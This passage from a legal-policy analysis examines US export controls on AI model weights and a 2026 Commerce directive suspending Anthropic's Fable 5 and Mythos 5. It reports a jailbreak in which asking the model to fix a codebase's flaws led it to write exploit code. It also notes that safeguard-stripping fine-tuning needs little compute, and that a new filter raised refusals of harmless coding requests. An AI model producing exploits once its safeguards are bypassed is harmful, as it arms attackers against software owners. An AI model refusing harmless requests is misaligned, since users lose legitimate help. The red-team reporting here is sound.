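The classification does not depend on how many operations the developer used to train the model, so a small model containing controlled chip designs could need a licence even if the largest chatbot did not.

For the weights of a general-purpose closed model, the most likely classification is the catch-all label EAR99. EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence. The label does not lift embargoes on countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, or the controls on particular users and uses. It also doesn't protect a model that BIS singles out by name, as the June 2026 order showed. If no such order applies, the change since 2025 looks like this:

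| Transfer of covered weights by a US laboratory | Under 4E091 | Today, if EAR99 |
|---|---|---|
| To its own server in Germany | License Exception AIA if storage was secure | No licence |
| To a bank in Brazil | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence |
| To an ordinary retailer in China | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence for the destination alone |
| To a company on the Entity List | Licence, normally refused | Usually a licence |
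| To a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff in California | No licence | No licence |

The Chinese retailer is the most surprising case, because under the ordinary classification its location in China would not block the sale. In practice, an American laboratory would almost never sell it a copy, because the laboratory would fear losing control of the model and the reaction in Washington.

The laboratory would still have to check what the retailer wanted the weights for. Part 744 of the EAR requires a licence for any item, including EAR99 items, if the exporter knows that the item is for certain weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in specified countries. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so the laboratory couldn't protect itself by ignoring the evidence. Part 744 also limits the support that US persons may give to such work, even when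 they supply no controlled item.

On 13 May 2025, along with the announcement about 4E091, BIS issued a policy statement explaining how these controls apply to AI. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter or US person first has to find out whether the chips or support will go towards training a model for a company based in a D:5 country, which is a red flag. If so, they then have to consider whether the finished model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

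BIS wrote the statement mainly about chips and data centres, but one example Steptoe reports covers any contract, service or employment by a US person that may assist such training. If the Chinese retailer asked the laboratory to send engineers to help fine-tune the weights, that would be a red flag, and the laboratory would have to find out who would use the result before going ahead. The laboratory may need no licence if the retailer only wants a model to recommend shoes, but it almost certainly needs one if the retailer has a contract with a Chinese military intelligence agency.

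BIS also warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List for training models on behalf of D:5 companies if those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the foreign companies had violated no rule. Once a company was listed, a US laboratory would usually need a licence to send it even EAR99 weights.

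## By what legal routes could a control on weights return?

BIS could require a licence for weights again without an act of Congress. It deleted 4E091, but weights trained in the United States are still subject to the EAR, so BIS would only have to add a new licence requirement. It could do that in a published rule, or in a private letter to one company, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. An agreement with allies or an act of Congress would take longer, but could cover things that BIS struggles to control alone.

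| Route | Speed | Reach | Exposure to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Hours | One company and the items the letter names | Few grounds to sue, but weak if BIS stretches a narrow power |
| Temporary classification | Weeks or months | Every exporter of the item, usually for a year | Low for weights |
| New ECCN by interim final rule | Months | Every exporter, indefinitely | Low for US-trained weights, higher for foreign-trained ones |
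| Agreement among allies | Years | Exporters in each country that changes its own law | Little in court, but one member may block it |
| Act of Congress | Months or years | Whatever Congress defines, including remote use | Mainly constitutional claims |

The speeds are rough estimates, apart from the letter's, which comes from the Anthropic case.

### The directive of 12 June

BIS can use an is-informed letter to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item, destination or user. Egan describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The government does not publish them, and they often precede public restrictions. In August 2022, for example, BIS sent letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about sales to China, and in October it published its first general rule on advanced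 chips.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to law firm HSF Kramer's alert *License to model* (2026).

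At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

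The restriction covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Checking passports would not have been enough, because the EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, so Anthropic would also have needed to know each user's immigration status.

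### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official told reporters that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (bypass its safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable.

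Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can rule out such jailbreaks.

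The company later confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, and that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but its claim is specific and outsiders can check it, and the government published nothing comparable. If a Chinese model can do the same thing, keeping Fable from foreigners gained little security in that instance. The test doesn't rule out that the technique could have extracted something worse, though Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes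 Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and said that a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department does such assessments. By Anthropic's account, researchers at that centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

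### How Commerce lifted the controls

Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. Lutnick wrote that officials had assessed the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the less protected model came back first, which makes sense if officials worried more about unknown users than about the model itself.

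Commerce lifted the rest on 30 June, eighteen days after the directive, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

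Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests from Fable users. The company's own commitments went further than Lutnick's conditions. It offered government testers early access to major new models, staff to work with them and a share of its computing power.

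### Which powers did Lutnick cite?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm alert Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS demand a licence for specific transfers of any item subject to the EAR, where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

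He did not rely on 4E091, although the 2025 rule was still legally in effect in June and BIS could have started enforcing it again. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, mistakenly says that BIS had rescinded the rule, and for that reason calls classification under an ECCN an unlikely path.

4E091 would not have done what officials wanted, because it applied to copies of the weights, did not cover ordinary use of a model and exempted permanent employees. If Mythos 5 met the definition, sending its weights abroad already formally required a licence, and the letter added a restriction on users.

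Both powers that Lutnick did cite fit the directive poorly. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked him in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

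The government has a reasonable answer on timing. Section 4817(b)(1) gives informing a person of a licence requirement as an example of an interim control, and such a control would be of little use if officials had to wait months for public comments. But the provision covers technology already identified through the statutory process, and on this point the critics seem to have the better reading. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, though that general request falls short of identifying Mythos 5.

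Section 744.22 has a different problem, because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries and Lutnick restricted all foreign persons. The best defence is that the power covers diversion, and a user in any country might pass the item on. This is persuasive for weights, since a single leaked copy is enough and nobody can recall it, but much less so for a user account, which Anthropic can monitor and close. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for restricting every foreign person on that basis.

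### Can using a hosted model be an export?

Sending a copy of the weights to another country is plainly an export. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for the government's powers because they are "the actual technology item itself". The dispute is over whether an export also occurs when a person types a question into Fable and reads the reply while the weights stay on the same server.

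BIS's past statements are the main evidence against calling this an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside its control when no technology or source code was transferred. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies widely rely on them.

To reach foreign users inside the United States, the government needs the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

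The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay has a good answer, based on ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from the compiled version to the source. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a release, it is hard to see why answering one question through a chatbot should count as one.

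The government could also base its argument on what the model writes. The EAR treats information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology, so a reply containing such information might be an export. Rozenshtein thinks the rules arguably cover a reply in which Fable gives a user in Moscow the technical details needed to build a controlled hacking tool. But they would not cover a reply unrelated to any controlled item, such as a soup recipe, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without saying which controlled items he had in mind.

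Officials would therefore have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous replies. Before the directive, Khawam and Tim Schnabel had argued that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fit badly with systems that generate endless answers for anonymous users. The Cato Institute (2026) quoted the passage the day after Anthropic received the letter.

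Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's broader case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a powerful model with civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to control. This is a good argument for controlling models, but weaker support for the claim that the present definition of an export covers a chat. Congress has been working on a bill that assumes the definition doesn't cover chats.

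Under the current text, using a hosted model is probably not an export of the model, though a reply that contains controlled information can be an export of that information. The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. That argument seems weaker, because the public received the model's answers while the weights stayed private.

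### What a letter can do without a category

The directive worked within hours, without an ECCN, a threshold or a published definition. A letter restricting only the weights would have been easier to obey, because a laboratory usually knows where its copies are and which employees can access them. It would also have had a stronger legal basis. But Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign staff from the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

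Commerce also obtained promises about future models, which it would not have got through an ordinary licence requirement for the existing ones. Other developers noticed, and in late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. HSF Kramer doubts that the scheme is really voluntary.

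A system like this depends heavily on who is in office and which companies they dislike. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Egan notes that some observers suspected officials had singled it out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A published category would at least apply to every developer whose model met the definition.

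The letter also applies only to the company that receives it. If three cloud providers hold copies of a model, BIS would have to notify each of them to impose the same licence requirement directly. A letter can cover only items that are subject to the EAR, so it gives BIS no new authority over a model that a French company trained in Paris.

No court ruled on any of this. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a US company whose staff in Canada had lost access, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the directive went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

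The government would probably have found Legion's suit harder to defend against than most export cases. Companies can usually challenge export decisions only by arguing that officials plainly exceeded their powers, and the advisory opinions and the wording on releases gave Legion specific grounds for that argument. If the letter had restricted only copies of the weights, Legion would very likely have lost on the question of what counts as an export, although its objection about the § 4817 process would have remained.

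### A temporary classification

BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for items that no entry covers yet. A letter replaces the Y, so weights classified as technology would be 0E521. Mayer Brown suggests using the category for AI models once officials identify which technical features concern them.

To use the category, the Commerce Department needs the Defense and State Departments to agree that the item gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. BIS then publishes a description, and exporters need a licence for every destination except Canada. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

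In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that helps people train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The description was narrow enough that most AI companies could ignore it. Weights would be harder to describe, because BIS would again need either a measure such as the number of operations used in training or a test of what a model can do. If BIS named individual models instead, the control would be a public version of the June letter.

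Classification under 0Y521 looks like the best of the quick routes for controlling weights. It is public, it binds every exporter equally, and its time limit forces officials to reconsider. It would not settle whether remote use counts as an export, because it classifies items and does not change the definition of an export.

### A new entry on the control list

BIS created 4E091 through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It could restore the control the same way, because Congress exempted it from the usual duty to consult the public first. Reusing the old text would save months of drafting, though the text needs corrections.

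Reaching agreement within the government can take longer than drafting a rule. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a rule meant to deal with what remained of the 2025 framework, but it published nothing on the subject until November. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

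BIS could base a new entry on a model's abilities instead of the number of operations used to train it. The June executive order calls for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models" with advanced cyber abilities, and BIS could borrow that definition. The entry would then target the danger that worried officials in June more directly, but companies would be unsure whether a model needs a licence until somebody had tested it.

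BIS could reduce its legal risk considerably by limiting the entry to weights of US origin. Claiming jurisdiction over models trained abroad would revive the objections to the foreign direct product rule. Either version could face a free speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The First Amendment risk is probably greatest if BIS requires a licence to publish weights, and smaller if it controls private transfers between companies.

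### An agreement with allies

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, is the main forum for coordinating export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Members agree on a common list, and each puts it into its own law. If weights were on the list, French officials would license exports of French models under French law, and the United States would not need to claim jurisdiction over them because of the chips used to train them.

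The Wassenaar Arrangement is a slow route. Its members agreed to control intrusion software (ECCN 4D004) in December 2013. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers protested, fearing they would need licences to share information about vulnerabilities. BIS returned to the arrangement to renegotiate the wording and published its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

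Russia could block a control on weights in the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it is a member and decisions require consensus. The United States and its partners have avoided this problem before by adopting controls in parallel. In September 2024 BIS published controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment that several allies were also adopting, and it created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. The same approach could work for weights if perhaps half a dozen governments agreed on a definition. They would have to trust each other's security checks, and some would want a guarantee that the United States could not suddenly cut off their access. European politicians were already calling the June directive a "kill switch".

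ECRA directs the State Department to propose that the relevant international groups control emerging technologies identified under § 4817. If a group has not adopted a proposal after three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping a unilateral US control.

### Bills in Congress

The *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, is the bill that bears most directly on the June dispute. It would add remote access to the activities that ECRA allows the government to control. According to Congress Docket's summary, the definition covers a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item subject to US jurisdiction. According to BillTrack50's summary, the person must also be in a different location from the item, and the access must pose a serious national security risk.

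The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, but model weights on a server in Virginia also fit the description of an item. The bill would allow BIS to require a licence to use a model, but would not oblige it to do so. Nobody would need a licence until BIS issued a rule or a letter, and a company could then argue in court over whether the condition about serious risk had been met.

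The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, nine months after its introduction, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, the lead sponsors said that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. A court could read this as a sign that BIS currently lacks power over remote access. Government lawyers would answer that Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about an existing power.

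The November 2026 rule on renting chips has probably made the bill somewhat less urgent. But the rule licenses the chips themselves, and that method is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the item stays where it is and anyone may be a customer.

Another bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8283, deals with people who take models without permission. It states that closed American models are essential to the country's economic and security interests, and it lists weights among the capabilities that outsiders might acquire without authorisation.

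Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a proposal in April 2026 that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models by improperly querying them. Officials would then consider putting these organisations on the Entity List or imposing sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Because the measures target the copiers, they would not require an American laboratory to get a licence before sending its own weights to other foreign customers, such as a bank in Brazil.

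The Treasury already uses the 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the law would still be an awkward substitute for ECRA, because an amendment bars controls on "informational materials". Legion had already argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are such materials.

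## What could a revived rule demand of foreign companies that hold US weights lawfully?

Whichever route officials took, ECRA would let them require licences only for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Act gives BIS no general power over a foreign company that merely possesses something American. A foreign host (a person or company abroad that stores weights or runs a model from them) generally needs no new licence if it received its copy lawfully, has kept it on the same machines and has used it for the same work.

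Most hosts will soon want further exports or approvals, such as the next version of the model, more chips or permission to give a copy to a sister company. BIS can attach conditions when it authorises these. This gives it more leverage over weights than over most goods, because laboratories replace their models often and each new version is a new export. Some demands would bind a host directly because of what it does with the weights, while others would bind it only because the host or its supplier relied on a licence, a licence exception or a contract.

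### Exporter, recipient or landlord?

The exporter is whoever sends the weights out of the United States, normally the laboratory. Under the EAR, the ultimate consignee is the main party that receives an item abroad, and the end user is the party that uses it. With weights, these roles depend mostly on who can decrypt and copy the file.

| Who has the weights | Likely role | Main responsibility |
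|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's subsidiary, on its own servers | Consignee and end user | Its own reexports and transfers |
| A cloud provider renting locked machines to the laboratory | Landlord | The building, unless its staff can open the weights |
| A cloud provider running the model for its own customers | Consignee and end user | The copy, and any copy it passes on |
| A bank or manufacturer with a private copy | Consignee and end user | The copy, and any copy it passes on |
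| A foreign government | Consignee and end user | The same on paper, but much harder to check |

Any of these holders can become a reexporter by sending a copy of the weights to another country. The same cloud provider might also host one laboratory's weights and be an end user of another's model, so BIS would have to look at each arrangement separately.

In License Exception AIA, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the ultimate consignee as the entity that owns the item. That works for chips, but a bank with a private copy of a model usually has only a contractual right to use it, so the laboratory that developed the model would arguably be the consignee of the bank's copy. This did little harm in 2025, because BIS used the definition only for paperwork. If a revived rule imposed heavier duties, it would be better to define the consignee as the entity that can copy the weights.

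BIS handled divided responsibility more sensibly in its data centre programme. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

### The possible demands

| Demand | Legal hook | Existing US use | Binds the host directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each onward transfer | ECRA's power over reexports and in-country transfers | Routine for controlled items | Yes |
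| Security standards | Condition of a licence or exception | Weights, in the 2025 rule | No |
| Certificates of ownership and end use | Condition of a licence or exception | Chips | No, but lying in one is a violation |
| Five years of records | EAR record-keeping rules, or a condition | General | Partly |
| Regular reports | Condition | Data centre programme, until November 2026 | No |
| Audits and site visits | Condition, or ECRA's power to check shipments | General | Partly |
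| Notice of theft | Condition | Chips in transit, until November 2026 | No |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Condition | Data centre programme, until November 2026 | Usually not |
| Limits on new customers | Licence for a change of end use, or a condition | Chips, since November 2026 | Yes, if BIS controls that end use |
| Deletion or return | Condition or contract | Return of some temporary exports | No |

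Of the demands a revived rule could make, a licence requirement for onward transfers has the best legal basis. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* counts sending an item from one foreign country to another "in any manner" as a reexport. Cloud systems often copy files between sites automatically, so a provider in Singapore could reexport weights to Indonesia without anyone deciding to do so. The EAR's encryption provision might exempt a backup, but not a working copy that the Indonesian site can decrypt.

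The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) counts a change of end use as a transfer within one country, although the bureau's guidance mentions only passing an item to another person. If a licence requirement applied, a bank that had received weights to detect fraud might need permission before using the same copy to search for vulnerabilities in other companies' software.

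The security standards would probably resemble the 2025 conditions on buildings, staff and outgoing data. BIS could make them a condition of the transfer to a new recipient, but it would find it harder to impose them on a company that already held a copy and wanted nothing further from the United States. The licence holder is responsible for the licence's conditions and for telling the other parties concerned about them in writing, so a laboratory would normally write the standards into its contract with the host.

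### Ownership, records and inspections

BIS already relies on certificates for chips. Under License Exception AIA, the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to companies based outside the listed destinations without permission. Certificates can also cover commercial matters. In January 2026, BIS required applicants for certain chip exports to China to certify that the United States had enough supply to avoid delaying American orders. For weights, BIS could ask the host to name its owners, describe how it would use the model, and promise not to give copies to anyone else.

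The headquarters of a host and its parent may reveal little about who controls it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm alert, advised chip exporters to trace ultimate beneficial owners, the people or companies at the end of the ownership chain. In its 2025 guidelines for approved data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked operators to report stakes held by companies based in China or another Country Group D:5 country. Even a company listed on an allied stock exchange was exempt only for stakes below one per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower. A Chinese investor in a company worth $2 billion would have reached that limit with 0.05 per cent of the shares. Operators also had to report debts to such investors.

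This would be a lot of work for a bank with one private copy. Asking a large host about its lenders as well as its shareholders seems reasonable, since a lender might be able to take control if the host ran out of money.

Operators in the data centre programme, which dates from BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), had to keep records for five years, allow on-site reviews and file half-yearly reports. In the 2025 version, BIS asked for an inventory every January and July and a separate count of chips every February and August. None of these reports had to list the copies of weights on the premises.

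A revived rule could easily require such a list, with the location of each copy and the names of those who could decrypt it. But inspectors can't count unlisted copies the way they can count chips. BIS also asked some operators how they would show that their chips had not left the country, and suggested timing signals to nearby secure servers. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a machine that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. This check can help locate a chip, but it can't detect whether somebody has copied the weights to a machine elsewhere.

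The EAR's general record-keeping rules would cover some hosts without a licence condition, but they apply to persons subject to US jurisdiction, and a foreign company might dispute that it is one. ECRA also lets officials check on shipments after delivery, but they normally need the cooperation of the host and its government to visit a foreign data centre. BIS would therefore do better to make inspectors' access a licence condition than to rely on its general powers.

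### Theft, fine-tuning and deletion

The 2025 guidelines gave operators 30 days to report chips that were stolen, lost or tampered with in transit. BIS set no comparable deadline for reporting stolen weights. Operators did have to tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement, which would cover some thefts, but not those that happened even though the operator had followed the rules.

A thirty-day reporting deadline would be far too long for weights, because the two-terabyte file in the earlier examples takes about 27 minutes to copy at ten gigabits a second. European data protection law generally requires a company to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, and that limit would be a better starting point. A host that expected to lose its licence after reporting a theft would have a reason to keep quiet, so BIS should probably promise some leniency to companies that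 report quickly.

For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the 25 per cent limit on fine-tuning at approved data centres is 5 × 10^25, or about seven weeks' work for the cluster of 30,000 chips in the earlier example. The limit could stop a host from turning an American model into a much stronger one, but it would do almost nothing to stop the host from removing safeguards, which can take a tiny fraction of that computing. Officials worried about safeguards would need to restrict the purpose of the fine-tuning or test the result.

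Fine-tuning is also hard to control directly, because a host that modifies its own copy for the same work has not transferred it to anyone. BIS might treat fine-tuning for a new purpose as a change of end use, but it would need to impose a condition to control any other fine-tuning.

A revived rule would have to state explicitly any duty to delete weights when a licence ends. In the 2025 rule, BIS described a licence's validity period as the time in which the exporter must make the export. That period was generally four years, and BIS shortened it to one year for advanced chips but not for weights. A host that lawfully received weights on the last day would not automatically have to delete them when the licence expired. The EAR already limit how long some items can be held abroad, since they require the return of some temporary exports that have not been consumed or destroyed.

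A host that returns the weights or certifies their deletion can still keep a copy. The most useful condition would be for the laboratory to keep the decryption keys and for the machines to decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware. The laboratory could then stop the model from restarting when permission ended. This would work for a cloud provider, but a bank that wanted a private copy so that it didn't depend on the laboratory might well refuse.

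### Section 744.24 as a model

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which added § 744.24, is the closest existing model for regulating foreign hosts. Under that rule, whether a company needs a licence to send chips to a data centre depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold of 12 million points also applies to linked data centres as a group, so two linked sites that each supplied a Chinese company with 7 million points would together exceed it.

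The duty to get a licence can also arise after the chips are sold. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips that each score 4,800 points and rents them to local banks. Two years later it moves 3,000 of them, totalling 14.4 million points, to a customer headquartered in Shanghai. It now needs a US licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company was not a party to the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get the licence, and reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

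BIS treated existing services differently. Data centres above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is odd wording for a legal duty, because it describes how BIS might restrict the company's future supplies, not a penalty for continuing to operate. A likely reason is that a data centre serving the same customer on the same chips has changed neither the end use nor the end user. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

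Several parts of this approach would work for weights:

- Weights of US origin stay under US jurisdiction wherever they are, so BIS could place duties on a later holder that had never dealt with the laboratory.
- BIS could license the weights according to whom the host serves, without calling each customer's access an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the chip rule as narrowing BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.
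- Section 744.24 has no minimum share of US content. Copying this would stop a host from escaping the control by adding enough value to an American model through further training.

BIS could require a licence when a host in Singapore begins to run a covered American model for a company in Shanghai. That would avoid much of the dispute over the June 2026 directive, because the host would be changing the end use of weights within a foreign country, which counts as an in-country transfer. The method would not work if the Shanghai company used a server in Virginia, because the weights would be in the United States.

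A rule for weights would probably need a threshold that determines which models it covers, and it would then apply to every copy of those models. The threshold based on processing performance would not carry over, because it measures how much computing a customer receives, and one copy of a model's weights is enough to cause most of the harm that worried BIS in 2025. Counting the customer's use of the model would do nothing about a customer with its own copy.

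A grace period would be a bigger problem for weights than for chips. A 90-day grace period for chips gives a Chinese customer 90 more days of computing. If that customer's parent company controls the host of a set of weights, it could copy them thousands of times in 90 days. BIS would have to forbid new copies and new access immediately, and allow the grace period only for continuing the existing service.

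BIS would also have less leverage over some companies that host weights than over growing data centres, which need more chips and so have reason to take the threat of future restrictions seriously. A bank that is satisfied with its current model, for example, may need nothing more from an American supplier. And a new § 744.24 for weights would mostly cover models trained in the United States, unless BIS restored its claim to weights trained abroad.

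### Weights already abroad

A new licence requirement would normally apply only to later exports, reexports and transfers. Foreign companies could keep the copies they already hold and go on using them for the same purpose. But if a company later gave a copy to another company, the new rule would apply to that transfer, even though the original export had needed no licence.

When BIS changes a rule, it often protects shipments already en route. The 2025 rule allowed goods en route on 15 May to arrive by 16 June, and Morrison Foerster reports a conditional 30-day allowance in the November 2026 rule. Such allowances make little sense for model weights, which can be transferred in half an hour. The more realistic risk is that a laboratory hurries to copy its weights abroad before a rule takes effect. BIS made the November 2026 rule public three days before its effective date, which would be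 enough time to copy weights to many servers.

An is-informed letter can interrupt a transfer that has already started. For certain weapons-related and other end-use controls, a rule added by BIS (2008) requires a company that learns of a licence requirement while goods are in transit to stop the transfer until it has a licence. That rule concerns movement, so it would not by itself require a host to remove weights that had already arrived.

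BIS faced a similar problem with chips in May 2026. On the 31st, BIS (2026) told exporters that chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent still needed a licence, even outside China. As Crowell & Moring explain, BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips because of this guidance. A similar statement would be sensible for ordinary hosts of older weights. It would give them a reason to cooperate, though few would base long-term plans on a promise that BIS could withdraw at any time.

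If weights seemed too dangerous to leave in place, officials would do better to start with the laboratory. They could ask it to withdraw keys, wipe its own foreign servers and use its contractual rights against other hosts. BIS could also make those steps a condition of the laboratory's next licence. None of this would force a customer to give up an unlocked copy held under a permanent contract.

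### Conflicts with local law

A foreign host has to obey the law where it operates, whatever it has promised BIS. The most common conflicts would probably be over information. Logs of how people use a model can contain personal data, and European data protection law restricts giving such data to foreign authorities. Employment and privacy rules may also limit how far a host can investigate its staff's past work for Chinese companies. BIS could reduce these conflicts by accepting summaries instead of full logs, and reports from local assessors instead of visits by US officials.

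A requirement to delete the weights is harder to reconcile with local law. A court might order a bank to preserve its copy of a model as evidence in a customer's lawsuit just as the bank's US licence expired. A licence should therefore let the company seal the weights and stop using them until the court lifts its order. If the local government ordered the company to hand over a copy, sealing the weights would not resolve the conflict, and the company would have to break either local or US law.

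The United States could settle some of this by agreement with host governments. In the 2025 guidelines, the Bureau of Industry and Security required an agreement between governments for data centres in the national part of its programme, although elsewhere in the same rule it wrote only that officials "may" seek assurances. A revived rule for weights would benefit from requiring an agreement. A host government that had agreed to inspections would be less likely to obstruct them, and its own officials could carry them out.

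### A Singapore cloud company changes hands

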